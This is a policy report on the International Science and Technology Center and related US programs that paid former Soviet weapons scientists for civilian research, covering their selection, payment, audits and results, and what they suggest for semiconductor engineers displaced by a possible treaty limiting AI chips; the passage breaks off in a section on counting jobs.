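# Employing displaced weapons and chip specialists to keep them out of covert programs

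## Why unemployed specialists became a security problem

Redirection means moving specialists out of weapons work, or other restricted work, into permitted civilian work, usually with outside money. The best-known attempt began in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union had broken up and while its weapons institutes were running out of money. The United States, Western Europe and Japan offered to pay the institutes' scientists to do civilian research at home. The donors feared that people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would otherwise sell that skill to a state that wanted such weapons.

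Proposals to govern artificial intelligence by limiting the chips it runs on raise a similar worry. If governments agreed to such limits, some semiconductor engineers might lose their jobs, and a state that meant to cheat would find their skills useful. How much the Soviet experience applies depends on what the donors feared in 1992 and whether displaced chip engineers would pose a similar risk.

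### Pay and status in the weapons institutes

*An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (National Research Council, 1996), written by a committee that visited Russian institutes, reports that nearly all Soviet science funding came from the central government and that applied work leaned heavily towards the military. The ministries for nuclear weapons and for missiles had a strong say over research budgets, and many of the country's best engineers worked for them. Funding began to fall in about 1985 and kept falling after the Soviet Union broke up. When the committee wrote, many institutes had 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets, salaries often went unpaid for months, and mid-level researchers were usually estimated to earn $100 a month. These figures date from the mid-1990s and don't show how far conditions had already declined in 1991 and 1992.

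In 1991, the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, spent about 25 percent of its budget on salaries and 40 to 50 percent on research and equipment. By 1995, it spent 65 percent on salaries and 5 to 7 percent on research and equipment. The director estimated that the whole budget had shrunk to about 5 percent of its 1991 value in real terms, though the committee could not tell what he had included in the comparison. Physicists who kept their jobs therefore had little money for research or equipment. Outside contracts rarely raised anyone's pay, because the institutes used the money to cover months of back salary. The committee also saw little hope that those who stayed in science would regain their former prominence, and others had already left for banking or trade.

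Some institutes suffered more than others. Arzamas-16, the closed nuclear weapons center at Sarov, claimed that its state budget had dropped to about a quarter of the pre-1991 level. But Glenn Schweitzer, an American who toured the institutes in those years, remembered Sarov as the least needy of them. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Glenn Schweitzer's Interview* (2018), he recalled that some institutes had shut down completely while the nuclear facilities were still busy. Institutes hoping for foreign grants had a reason to stress their poverty, and Schweitzer was speaking from memory about 25 years later. Both accounts could be true, because a quarter of Sarov's very large former budget may still have been more than most institutes had.

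### The fear of a brain drain

In January 1992 Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, said the agency estimated that nearly one million people had worked in Soviet nuclear weapons research and production, and that 1,000 to 2,000 of them could design a weapon (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* added an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 people with experience producing plutonium or enriched uranium, either of which can fuel a bomb. Tens or hundreds of thousands more had skills useful for ballistic missiles.

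By Gates's figures, only one or two people in every thousand could design a bomb. A donor with limited money had to find those few, which is harder than funding an institute.

Gates also said that specific reports of nuclear proliferation from the former Soviet Union had turned out to be false or remained unconfirmed. The fear arose because badly paid specialists had rare skills and some states wanted bombs, though there were no known cases yet. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, cites estimates that only five to ten percent of the scientists who left the field sought permanent work abroad. But a weapons program may need only a handful of people, and there was some concern that those leaving the country were the better scientists.

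### Nunn-Lugar and the ISTC

A failed coup in August 1991 hastened the end of the Soviet state. That November, the US Congress approved $500 million in aid from the defense budget, in a measure led by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and soon named after them. Of this, $400 million was to help transport, store, safeguard and destroy weapons, and $100 million was to transport humanitarian aid (Alessi and Lehman, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, 1998). Most of the money was for handling weapons rather than supporting the specialists who had worked on them. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories had begun visiting their Russian counterparts but had no large sums to offer them.

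In 1991 Germany proposed an international program to support weapons scientists. In February 1992 the United States, Germany and Russia proposed the International Science and Technology Center, or ISTC. The European Community then took Germany's place, Japan joined, and the parties signed the agreement in Moscow on 27 November 1992. In its preamble, as printed in the National Research Council's *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (1996), they recognized the need for a center that would "minimize incentives to engage in activities that could result in" proliferation. The center could make peaceful work more attractive but had no power to stop anyone from leaving.

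Then the agreement stalled. Alessi and Lehman blame a pause in mid-1992 to translate the text into the Community's official languages. During that pause, the agreement got caught up in the fight between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament, then called the Supreme Soviet. As many as five parliamentary committees took part in the debate. Opponents said that diplomatic status would allow the center's staff to spy, that its currency privileges would invite illegal dealing, that the text did too little to protect intellectual property, and that foreign auditors would get into sensitive sites. Some of this was politics, but the complaint about access had some basis, because the agreement gave the center and its funders the right to examine project work on site.

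Schweitzer, who became the center's first director, arrived in Moscow in July 1992 and found one unpaid assistant and one man from the security services. By his account, the scientists at Sarov at first opposed the center as an intrusion, but a year later their plea to the parliament saved it. By the time the center could open, $67 million for projects was sitting in bank accounts. The deadlock finally broke after Yeltsin dissolved the Supreme Soviet in the autumn of 1993. On 27 December the four parties signed a protocol that let the center start on a temporary basis, and it began work on 2 March 1994. The temporary arrangement was still in place when Russia moved to leave in 2010. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, the Russian president's decree had to cover the protocol on temporary application.

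Twenty-five months had passed since the proposal. The International Science Foundation, set up in 1992, moved faster and soon made more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500 each, but it supported basic research, and the CIA was worried about weapons designers. Anyone planning a similar program should take the delay seriously, because the donors treated the problem as urgent in early 1992 and their center still funded no projects until 1994.

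These programs began after the Cold War, though people often call them Cold War programs. A center like the ISTC could not have been run inside a hostile Soviet Union, because it depended on the Russian government as a partner. The government sat on the governing board, provided the building and had to agree in writing to every project on Russian soil.

### Why people can matter more than documents

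MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that making a bomb takes more than a blueprint. If a stolen blueprint were enough, keeping scientists at home would protect very little. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and send, from tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride couldn't say how they do it, and they teach a child by showing and by letting the child fall off. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, so it moves when people move. It also decays when people stop practicing, and it can die out if nobody learns it from them.

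*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their work, recalls that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the first atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. A reprint of their paper in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) describes the sociologists' interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models only approximate reality. Designers fill the gap with judgment, which they acquire by working beside experienced colleagues and taking part in tests.

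The most telling cases come from the spread of nuclear weapons. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but copying the design still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. According to US officials, China later gave Pakistan a successfully tested bomb design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies but had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi trace much of that failure to a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed Iraq's likely source of plutonium.

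They acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. Most of these states had to produce their plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so the years they took don't measure the difficulty of design alone. Some of the designers they interviewed wanted nuclear testing to continue, and so had a reason to stress what can be learned only from testing. A group willing to take shortcuts might also build a crude device fairly quickly.

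The history of early bomb programs also complicates the use of this argument to defend the ISTC. Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet its own bomb took longer to build than the original. The Soviet Union, France and China succeeded without extensive personal contact with people who had already built one. An experienced recruit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a weapons program. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a state needs, including fissile material, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A recruit can save time by helping a program avoid dead ends and failed castings. A redirection program that keeps such people at home should therefore be expected to slow a covert program, and to stop it only in some cases.

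### The same problem with chips

No compute-limiting treaty is in force, but one would cap or monitor the chips and computation used to develop AI. Developers train the most capable systems on very large numbers of advanced chips, which come from a small number of factories, known as fabs. For the finest patterns, fabs rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. With so few sources, inspectors could in principle count chips as they leave the fab and follow them to data centers. This works only if the inspectors know about every fab. Suppose a treaty allows each party 100,000 advanced chips, and a party that already has its full allowance secretly builds a fab that makes 5,000 a month. After twenty months it has twice its allowance, and every site it has declared still passes inspection. The other parties have then limited themselves without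 getting the same restraint in return, and even a well-founded suspicion of such a fab might persuade them to leave the treaty.

A state can hide a facility more easily than it can run one without skilled people. If chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge anywhere near as much as bomb design does, the engineers who lost their jobs under the treaty are among the hardest things for a secret fab to find.

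### Four routes into a covert program

A covert program is weapons work or chip production that a state or group hides from other states or from treaty inspectors. A specialist who has lost his or her work can end up in one in four ways:

1. Emigration. The specialist moves to another state and joins its program there.
2. Advice sold from home. The specialist stays put and sells knowledge by correspondence or on short trips abroad.
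3. Recruitment by the home state. The specialist's own government hires him or her for secret work, or orders him or her to do it.
4. The intact team. Nobody does anything forbidden yet, but the specialist's old group stays together, and the home state can put it back to work on the day it decides to break out of the treaty, that is, to leave or openly violate it and rebuild quickly.

Donors in the 1990s designed their programs to keep weapons specialists from emigrating or from selling advice abroad while still living in Russia. Alessi and Lehman describe the ISTC's purpose as keeping weapons scientists at home and away from "troublesome proliferant countries", and PONARS Eurasia adds the concern that some would live in Russia and travel abroad to sell what they knew. In both cases the buyer is foreign and the Russian government supports the donors, or at least does not oppose them.

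Recruitment by the home state was hardly a concern, at least for nuclear weapons. Russia was a nuclear power and meant to remain one, so a designer who went back to work on Russian warheads did not spread weapons expertise to another country. Biological weapons were different, since the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited Russia from having them. Under a compute-limiting treaty, the home state is an obvious suspect because it has the engineers, has authority over them, and may have the strongest reason to cheat. A program that needs that government's written consent for each project, as the ISTC did, gives little protection if the government is the recruiter.

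Keeping a team intact poses the opposite problem. The ISTC funded work mainly at institutions inside Russia and its neighbors, which tended to keep colleagues together and in practice. This did not undermine the donors' purpose, because Russia was entitled to its nuclear weapons. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies that a forbidden skill fades only if people stop using and teaching it, and they suggest that a gap of about two generations might be long enough. A chip program modeled on the ISTC could pay a fab's engineers to stay where they are and keep in practice, which would preserve the team their home state would need for a breakout. Scattering the engineers would weaken the team but make more of them available to foreign buyers.

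## How the ISTC chose, paid and checked weapons scientists

When the ISTC opened in March 1994, its donors had money but no complete list of the people they wanted to reach. The Soviet Union had spread its weapons research over several hundred institutes, which employed an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when the country collapsed. That figure appears in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for the US Congress. The estimate came from officials at the ISTC and at its smaller sister body in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), which began funding projects in 1995. It is far larger than the CIA's figure of 1,000 to 2,000 bomb designers because it covers chemical, biological and missile specialists as well as nuclear ones. It leaves out thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

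ISTC officials also had in mind a much smaller group of core experts on weapons of mass destruction and missiles, which they put at 3,000 people in 1995, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995).

### Choosing people through projects

The donors funded projects rather than individuals, so they had to make sure that enough of each project's staff had dangerous skills. The ISTC set no minimum, and each donor made its own rule. The United States required 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons-related experience, according to the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996). By 2001 the United States used a lower percentage but a narrower definition, and reviewers recommended rejecting a project if fewer than half of its scientists were former senior weapons scientists. The United States still shared the cost of some such projects with other donors.

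The ISTC did not require every project participant to be a weapons scientist. Alessi and Lehman, who both sat on the center's board, explain that weapons scientists often had to work outside their specialties when they took up civilian research, and that colleagues with no weapons background could help them.

The rule depended on knowing who had worked on weapons. In 2001 GAO found that the State Department, which ran the American side of the program, could not verify this independently. It relied on the scientists' own governments to certify that the scientists had enough expertise to pose a risk. Those governments wanted foreign money for their institutes, so they had a reason to certify scientists too readily. The National Research Council's committee believed that the roughly 1,200 scientists with ISTC grants at Sarov came from weapons work, but admitted that this was hard to verify.

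The State Department also did not know what share of the target group it had reached. By the end of 2000, American money had paid about 9,700 senior scientists, which was 32 percent of the total if there were 30,000 of them and 13 percent if there were 75,000. The department replied that anecdotal evidence suggested all the donors together had reached about half. But the group had changed since 1991, because an unknown number of people had retired, died or found other work. Directors at some institutes told GAO that about half their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, before the ISTC had paid anyone. They said most of those who left were junior scientists, technicians and support staff.

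Chemical and biological weapons scientists were much harder to reach than other specialists. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense had never submitted a proposal, so the donors had no access to their scientists. In the mid-1990s only 7 percent of the scientists with ISTC grants had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the National Research Council committee thought too few for the size of the threat.

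Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other nuclear weapons design laboratory, received the most grants. Yet the committee thought foreign recruiters were less of a risk at Sarov than elsewhere, because the city was remote and the government tightly controlled its residents' movements. So the ISTC had concentrated its grants on people whose knowledge was very dangerous but who would have found it hard to leave. This was reasonable, because even one departing bomb designer could do great damage. But a scientist at an open institute with less dangerous knowledge might have been more likely to sell it, and counting participants doesn't show which of the two a program should pay first.

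### From proposal to contract

One project at Sarov used a laser to look for leaks in gas pipelines by comparing absorption at two wavelengths of light. The researchers worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory and hoped that Gazprom, the Russian gas company, would become a customer. A project like this had to pass several stages before anyone received money.

The team first wrote a proposal. The center's rules, printed in the National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), required it to give the manager, participants, location, expected results and duration, and to divide the budget into salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overhead. Alessi and Lehman add that the proposal listed the scientists' names, specialties and experience. Because an institute had to name its people in advance, it could not win money for an unspecified group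 and then distribute it as it liked. It could still list favored staff, or people who would do little of the work.

Next the proposal needed the host government's written consent. This protected Russia's secrets, since officials could stop a project that would bring foreigners too close to sensitive work. It also protected the donors, because the founding agreement, as printed by the National Research Council, required the consent to include a promise of access for monitors and auditors. However, a government could keep a whole institute out of the program by doing nothing. If it had not answered after 30 days, the ISTC's director notified the board of the delay, but the project still could not go ahead without the government's consent.

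The center then sent the proposal to scientific advisers appointed by the parties. Each could obtain up to three expert reviews and had 30 days to respond. The reviewers considered whether the work had merit and whether the team could do it in the time proposed, which was meant to keep the program from paying for pretend research. But the advisers struggled with the workload, and in a March 1996 review of the center, the parties admitted that it was "difficult or impossible" for the advisers to meet the deadlines.

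Each donor also ran its own checks. By 2001, the American process handled about 1,000 proposals a year from the two centers, and officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy took part. They first looked for conflicts with US policy, such as an institute working with Iranian scientists in areas of proliferation concern. This step depended heavily on what individual reviewers happened to know about the institutes.

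Reviewers also checked whether a civilian project might help a weapons program. They turned down a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Other cases were harder to judge. In 1995 the United States was supporting a commercial streak camera, an instrument for recording extremely brief events, even though such cameras can also be useful in nuclear testing. American officials told GAO that they would not fund work that advanced Russian weapons technology, but that they could fund a civilian use of technology Russian weapons scientists already had, if it gave the right people meaningful work. This distinction was especially hard to make in biology, where offensive and defensive research can look almost the same.

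A proposal could pass all these tests and still get no money. Before a March 2001 meeting, American reviewers considered 148 proposals for the Moscow center and judged 92 suitable, but funded only 31. They preferred projects with many senior scientists, strong research or an institute of particular concern. Sometimes they chose weaker research because the institute worried them more. That made sense for a security program, but it meant a grant was not always a sign of scientific quality.

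The governing board made the formal decision on each project by consensus. Russia and the other recipient countries took no part in this consensus because the host country had already given or refused its consent. Any donor could block a project, even one it was not paying for. This protected each donor from being drawn into work it considered dangerous, but it also let one donor hold up a project that all the others supported. The statute allowed 45 days for the advisers' review and normally at least another 45 for the board, so even a smooth approval took about three months. The board met only two or three times a year, which could add months more.

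After approval, the center's staff and the research team negotiated a binding contract that set a work plan and schedule and specified which rooms, equipment, records and people the monitors could see. The State Department sometimes insisted on an American collaborator, closer oversight or more money for the scientists to travel to the West. If the institute broke the terms, the center or the donor could end the project and demand all the money back. But an institute months behind on wages would have had trouble repaying the money, so the threat to stop future grants was probably more useful than the right to a refund.

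### Paying people directly

The ISTC paid participants directly, not through their institute. Scientists filled in timesheets, and the institute sent the center a financial report every three months. After checking the report, the center put the money into each person's bank account. It also bought equipment itself. The institute received an overhead payment of up to 10 percent of the project's cost for expenses such as heat and electricity. In 1995, the institute received this payment only after completing the work successfully.

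These arrangements made it hard for a director to take the salaries or use them to pay old bills. They also kept the money out of the Russian treasury. The founding agreement exempted the scientists' grants from income tax and imported project equipment from customs duties. The ISTC (2022) still advertised direct, tax-free grant payments 28 years after it opened.

According to the National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996), directors could still reduce what a grant was worth to its recipient by reallocating the recipient's other salary and research funds to keep pay more equal among employees. For example, if a scientist earned $2,200 from the ISTC and the director moved $500 of the scientist's ordinary salary to colleagues, the scientist would gain only $1,700. The other $500 would in effect have gone to people the donors had never screened, even though every payment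 had reached the right bank account.

The direct payments seem to have given the center a good reputation. One scientist told the committee that, unlike many institutions in Russia at the time, the ISTC was not corrupt. She had a grant from the center, so she was not a neutral source.

### Visits and audits

At least once during each project, technical specialists and accountants spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in private about their work, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at experiments, prototypes or computer models. In private, a scientist could report a false timesheet without the manager listening. The center's staff did not watch the work from day to day, though, and a one-day visit was a limited check on a project that could last two and a half years.

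Between visits, the team sent in technical reports, and its members contacted the center about once a week to buy equipment, arrange travel or use computers. Foreign collaborators could also tell the center whether the research was making progress. GAO found plenty of such contact in 2001. In 1996, however, researchers at several institutes had complained to the National Research Council committee that their American partners did little, and many foreign collaborators seemed to make only one short visit a year. Each of the center's project managers then handled about 16 projects and also had to help scientists write proposals and contracts.

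Most of the monitors were Russian or Ukrainian and worked under managers from the donor countries. Many had once been weapons scientists themselves, according to the State Department, which trusted their work. They knew the language and could probably recognize weak research more easily than an outside accountant could, but they might also have had friends or loyalties in the institutes they were checking. GAO examined 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centers had generally followed their procedures. The sample was not random, and a center could have followed its procedures and still missed a careful fraud.

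The Defense Department also audited a selection of the American-funded projects, completing 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. The auditors checked equipment and timesheets and made sure that the people on the project were the ones in the work plan. On 44 of the audits, technical experts also judged whether the results matched the hours claimed. An accountant alone might see that a timesheet was complete without knowing whether the experiment would have taken the 80 days claimed.

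Most of the problems were small. In Ukraine, the worst violation STCU officials had found was by a scientist who charged for time he spent in the hospital and later repaid the money. Some scientists had claimed more than the limit of 220 days a year. Others had entered the number of days in the original budget, regardless of how many they had worked. When auditors asked, the scientists usually said they had worked more than they claimed, and for many projects the technical experts thought this was probably true. But on two projects at a Russian institute, some scientists could not show they had done the work they charged for. The State Department stopped funding new projects at the institute until it had settled the matter.

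The auditors also had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, which left time to tidy up the records, and they could look only at the parts of an institute connected with the project. More visits would not have removed either limit. GAO pointed out that the auditors could not confirm whether someone else was paying a scientist for the same hours.

Russia had a good reason to limit access, though. At Sarov, some important equipment was in classified areas, and some of the Russians there worried that center staff from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for weapons secrets. An inspector who learned how a warhead worked would have become a proliferation risk, so the donors could not reasonably demand to see everything. They had to accept that an institute could hide misconduct in its classified areas.

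### How many people, and at what cost

The program grew quickly, but its published totals do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Program | Projects | Value | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1995 | ISTC | 130 approved | $60 million | 8,200 scientists and engineers | GAO |
| March 1996 | ISTC | not given | not given | about 12,500 scientists and engineers | National Research Council |
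| Mid-1998 | ISTC | 593 funded | nearly $175 million | 21,000 scientists and engineers | Alessi and Lehman |
| March 2001 | ISTC and STCU | not given | $328.5 million | about 21,000 senior scientists only | GAO |

The participation figures for 1998 and 2001 are both 21,000 by coincidence. The 1998 figure includes everyone on the Moscow center's projects, while the 2001 figure includes only senior scientists but covers both centers. Participation therefore did not stay flat over those three years.

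Early totals also overstated how many people were at work. The 8,200 people in the 1995 figure belonged to projects the board had approved, but by that May the ISTC had paid out only $2.8 million for salaries and related project costs. In all of 1995, just 333 senior scientists worked on projects funded by the American science center program. The number reached 1,792 in 1996 and peaked at 6,824 in 1999. These figures leave out people paid by other donors, but they show how long it took for board approvals to become jobs.

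Based on the 1998 figures, the ISTC had committed about $8,300 per participant ($175 million divided by 21,000). Projects averaged 30 months, so that comes to roughly $3,300 per person per year, including equipment, travel and overhead. The true amount per person would be higher if the 21,000 counted people again when they joined a second project.

The later total suggests a similar cost. The $328.5 million comes to about $15,600 for each senior scientist, but it also paid their junior colleagues. More than half of the participants in American-funded projects were senior. If the same was true of all the donors' projects, the two centers had paid fewer than 42,000 people, at an average cost of at least $7,800 each. The donors paid separately for the centers' running costs, which were expected to be $6.3 million in 2001.

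Such small sums mattered because Russian wages were low. A mid-level researcher earned $100 a month, so $8,300 was almost seven years' pay. In 2001 the centers paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The tax exemption and the limit on overhead made the money go further. Russia also provided the ISTC's building and local staff and covered indirect costs such as the scientists' housing and health care. A donor could not expect to run a similar program for $8,300 a person in a country where engineers are well paid.

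### The half-time problem

ISTC grants rarely paid for all of a person's working time. They covered about 50 percent on average, according to the National Research Council committee. Participants usually kept their jobs at their old institutes, many of which still worked on weapons, and they could spend the rest of their time on weapons work without breaking the contract.

In 1995 GAO criticized the program because scientists could receive its grants while still working on weapons. It had reviewed about 10 percent of the center's projects and found that some scientists spent as little as 10 percent of their time on them. Officials and grant recipients confirmed that no rule prevented the scientists from doing weapons work the rest of the time. GAO did not claim that its sample was representative, and it did not report that anyone was doing both jobs. It also objected that the Defense Department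 had told Congress the money went to "former" weapons scientists, when many still worked for weapons institutes.

Newspapers that had seen a draft of GAO's report suggested that American aid might be paying for Russian weapons research. GAO had not made that accusation, and the National Research Council committee found no evidence that ISTC money supported military work.

American officials replied that the center existed to stop the spread of weapons expertise and to encourage civilian work. They had never intended it to stop Russian scientists from working on Russian weapons, though they prohibited the use of ISTC funds for such work. Center officials also doubted that most participants had much other work, saying that scientists kept their institute jobs mainly for social benefits the center did not provide. That was plausible when institutes were short of money, but nobody was checking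 how the scientists spent the rest of their time.

The committee thought part-time support was desirable because it brought weapons scientists into contact with foreigners and encouraged openness. It also let the ISTC support about twice as many scientists as it could have paid full time on the same budget.

The officials' reply has an important weakness, because money for civilian work can free other money for weapons. If a grant pays half of a physicist's salary, the institute may be able to keep a weapons team it would otherwise have lost. Some members of Congress argued that aid to Russia was helping its military in this way. American reviewers considered, for each proposal, whether the grant might keep a weapons institute going.

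The donors could accept that drawback for nuclear weapons, which Russia was entitled to keep, but not for the biological weapons it had renounced. In 2001 the United States was still unsure what Russia meant to do with the biological weapons capability it had inherited.

The scientists could also use their free time to make sales abroad, which the program was supposed to prevent. According to the 2001 figures, about 75 percent of the 6,544 senior scientists who worked on American-funded projects in 2000 did so for 100 days or fewer, and nearly half for 50 days or fewer. Only 207 worked 200 days or more; the centers defined full-time work as 220 days. Some may have spent other days on projects for different donors, but the State Department had no formal way to learn what other research they were doing, or for whom. It replied that following thousands of scientists outside the program would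 be impractical, although it kept in touch with some of them.

The program therefore depended on making scientists less willing to sell what they knew, and a small amount of work could raise their income substantially. Fifty days at $20 a day brought in $1,000, while the average Russian worker earned about $880 a year for 220 days at $4 a day. A scientist who could earn a normal annual wage in ten weeks had less need of a foreign buyer, though the money might not have been enough to make them refuse a very large offer. The centers' timesheets could not show whether the program actually kept people from selling their skills.

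## Creating lasting civilian jobs and ending the subsidy

An ISTC project lasted about 30 months on average, and the extra income stopped when the project did. A physicist whose institute still paid late, or not at all, then had the same money problems as before and the same knowledge to sell. The grants gave only temporary relief, so the donors had to decide what to do when they ended. They could keep renewing them, wait until the Russian state could pay its scientists again, or try to create civilian jobs that would last without foreign money.

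In 1994 the US Department of Energy started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) to supplement weapons scientists' salaries in the short term and find them permanent private-sector work in the long term. In 2006 the department brought IPP under a wider name, Global Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (GIPP). By late 2007 it had spent about $309 million on the program, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

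### A laboratory, an institute and a company

In one IPP project, the Paton Electric Welding Institute in Ukraine worked on a way to repair turbine airfoils. The engine maker Pratt and Whitney was its American business partner, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee oversaw the work for the Energy Department.

A project usually began with a proposal from a scientist at one of the department's laboratories, who listed the participants and marked each as having direct experience with weapons of mass destruction, experience with the underlying technology, or neither. The company had to match the department's contribution in cash or in staff time and equipment. It also had to join the United States Industry Coalition, an association of the program's business partners, which checked that the proposal had commercial potential and at least the outline of a business plan. Other laboratories,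 the Energy Department and the Departments of State and Defense then reviewed the proposal before the institute could start.

In the partnership, the department wanted weapons scientists in civilian work, the institute wanted income, and the company wanted a product. The work would lead to permanent jobs only if the company ended up with something it could sell and had a reason to keep paying people in Russia or Ukraine to work on it.

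Few projects became self-supporting businesses. By October 2007 the department had funded 447 early projects that had no company partner and were meant to get scientists working quickly. Another 479, some of them still drafts, had a partner. Only three were self-supporting ventures, and the last ended in 2001. A project could still lead to jobs without becoming a business, but the department then depended on the partner company to provide them.

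Problems at partner companies also delayed projects. One project was to build up banks of chemical compounds for industrial use. About three years in, a larger company bought the American partner and lost interest in the project, which sat idle for three or four years while the department tried to revive it. It finished eight years after it began. Another project stopped when its partner went bankrupt, and finding a new one took two years. A software project fell more than six months behind because key staff had left the Russian institute for better-paid jobs elsewhere before the program could create new work for them.

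### The money that stayed in the United States

GAO's first audit of IPP, in 1999, found that 63 percent of the program's money had been spent in the United States, leaving only 37 percent for the institutes and scientists the program was meant to help. Some of the US spending was hard to avoid, because the American laboratories wrote the proposals and supervised the work.

The department then limited its laboratories to 35 percent of each project's funding, stopped funding basic research and brought in Defense Department auditors. It also began paying scientists directly through the ISTC, the STCU or the U.S. Civilian Research and Development Foundation, all of which were exempt from local taxes. Congress wrote a 35 percent limit for the laboratories into law. It also barred the program from paying anyone who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles. Congress banned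 payments to anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them, but did not extend this ban to people still working on nuclear weapons.

In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Robinson (2008) testified for GAO that the department had carried out GAO's 1999 recommendations. The reforms redirected money by limiting the laboratories' share, but that limit could not ensure that the rest reached the scientists it was meant for. Read strictly, the law required everyone the program paid to be a former weapons scientist, but the department's guidance asked for only 60 percent of each project's participants to have relevant experience from before 1991.

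### Jobs for the closed cities

IPP worked with about 200 institutes in several countries. In 1998 the department added the Nuclear Cities Initiative for the ten closed cities that had formed the core of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. Many were remote, and they were so secret that no public map showed them until 1992, as GAO notes. The initiative was meant to create lasting jobs there and help Russia shrink its weapons complex faster.

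Closing weapons plants and creating civilian jobs depended on each other. If Russia closed a plant in a city with no other large employer, specialists would lose their jobs, as the donors feared. But new jobs would only add to the city's income, without reducing its weapons work, if the plant stayed open. The cities' isolation also made it hard to start a business there, since a company had to reach a remote site and bring foreigners into a closed area.

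The initiative depended on an agreement between the American and Russian governments. They did not renew it when it expired, and the department ended the initiative in September 2006. IPP had no such agreement, so it had to pay people through other organizations, but it also had no expiry date set by treaty. A formal agreement can give a donor firmer rights, though each renewal gives the host a chance to end the program without denouncing it.

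### Who received the money

As of April 2007, the Energy Department reported that IPP had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. From October 2006 to December 2007, GAO checked this and other claims. It chose 207 of the program's 929 projects for closer study, to cover a range of locations, laboratories and costs. It also interviewed officials at 15 Russian institutes, 7 Ukrainian institutes and 14 American companies.

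Only 97 of the 207 projects had usable records of who had been paid. On 42 of the others, nobody had received any money yet, and another 14 were inactive. For the remaining 54, the records were too old or too unreliable, partly because the department had not collected lists of participants before 2000. On the forms they filled in to get paid, 3,472 of the 6,453 participants in the 97 projects, or 54 percent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. These people received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants. Of the 97 projects, 58 fell short of the department's 60 percent rule. On a $1 million project to develop an accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid had claimed no weapons experience.

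The auditors had picked the projects by judgment, so GAO warned against applying its findings to IPP as a whole. If the same proportions did hold across the program, about 7,700 of the 16,770 would have claimed weapons experience.

The forms were also an imperfect guide, because participants described their own backgrounds. A participant might exaggerate their weapons experience to help the institute win another project, or stay silent about it out of habit or fear of breaking secrecy rules. In 2005 Defense Department auditors found that 90 percent of the people on one project to detect biological contamination had no weapons experience. Officials at the American laboratory in charge insisted the auditors were wrong and said the scientists were under orders not to discuss their past. But according to GAO, nothing had stopped the project's leader and other scientists from declaring weapons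 backgrounds on their payment forms.

The laboratories often relied on their own staff's knowledge of an institute, which could be badly mistaken. An official at one laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project was supporting Soviet-era biological weapons scientists. In July 2007 the Russian project leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work, and the department canceled the project that month. The department had few other ways to check participants' backgrounds. The Russian government refused to supply résumés, and three laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds.

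The department said it put each project through at least eight stages of review, but it usually checked only the leading scientists and a few of their colleagues. Institutes could also change the staff after the review. One project proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152, and the files contained no sign that anyone had reviewed the additions. A Ukrainian project to develop straw-fired boilers paid 24 people, only five of whom were on the department's approved list of 18. Checking names before a project starts is of little use unless someone checks them again before each payment.

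The department replied that financial records for all its projects showed that most participants did have weapons experience and that these participants had received most of the money. The auditors said they had no way to assess this and doubted that the department could have examined all the records in the time it had to comment. The true share is still in dispute. But a program that had run for 13 years should have been able to show whom it had paid without a special audit.

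### Counting the jobs

The department also reported 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, which it attributed to 50 successful projects. The choice of sample matters much less here, because the auditors reviewed 48 of the 50.

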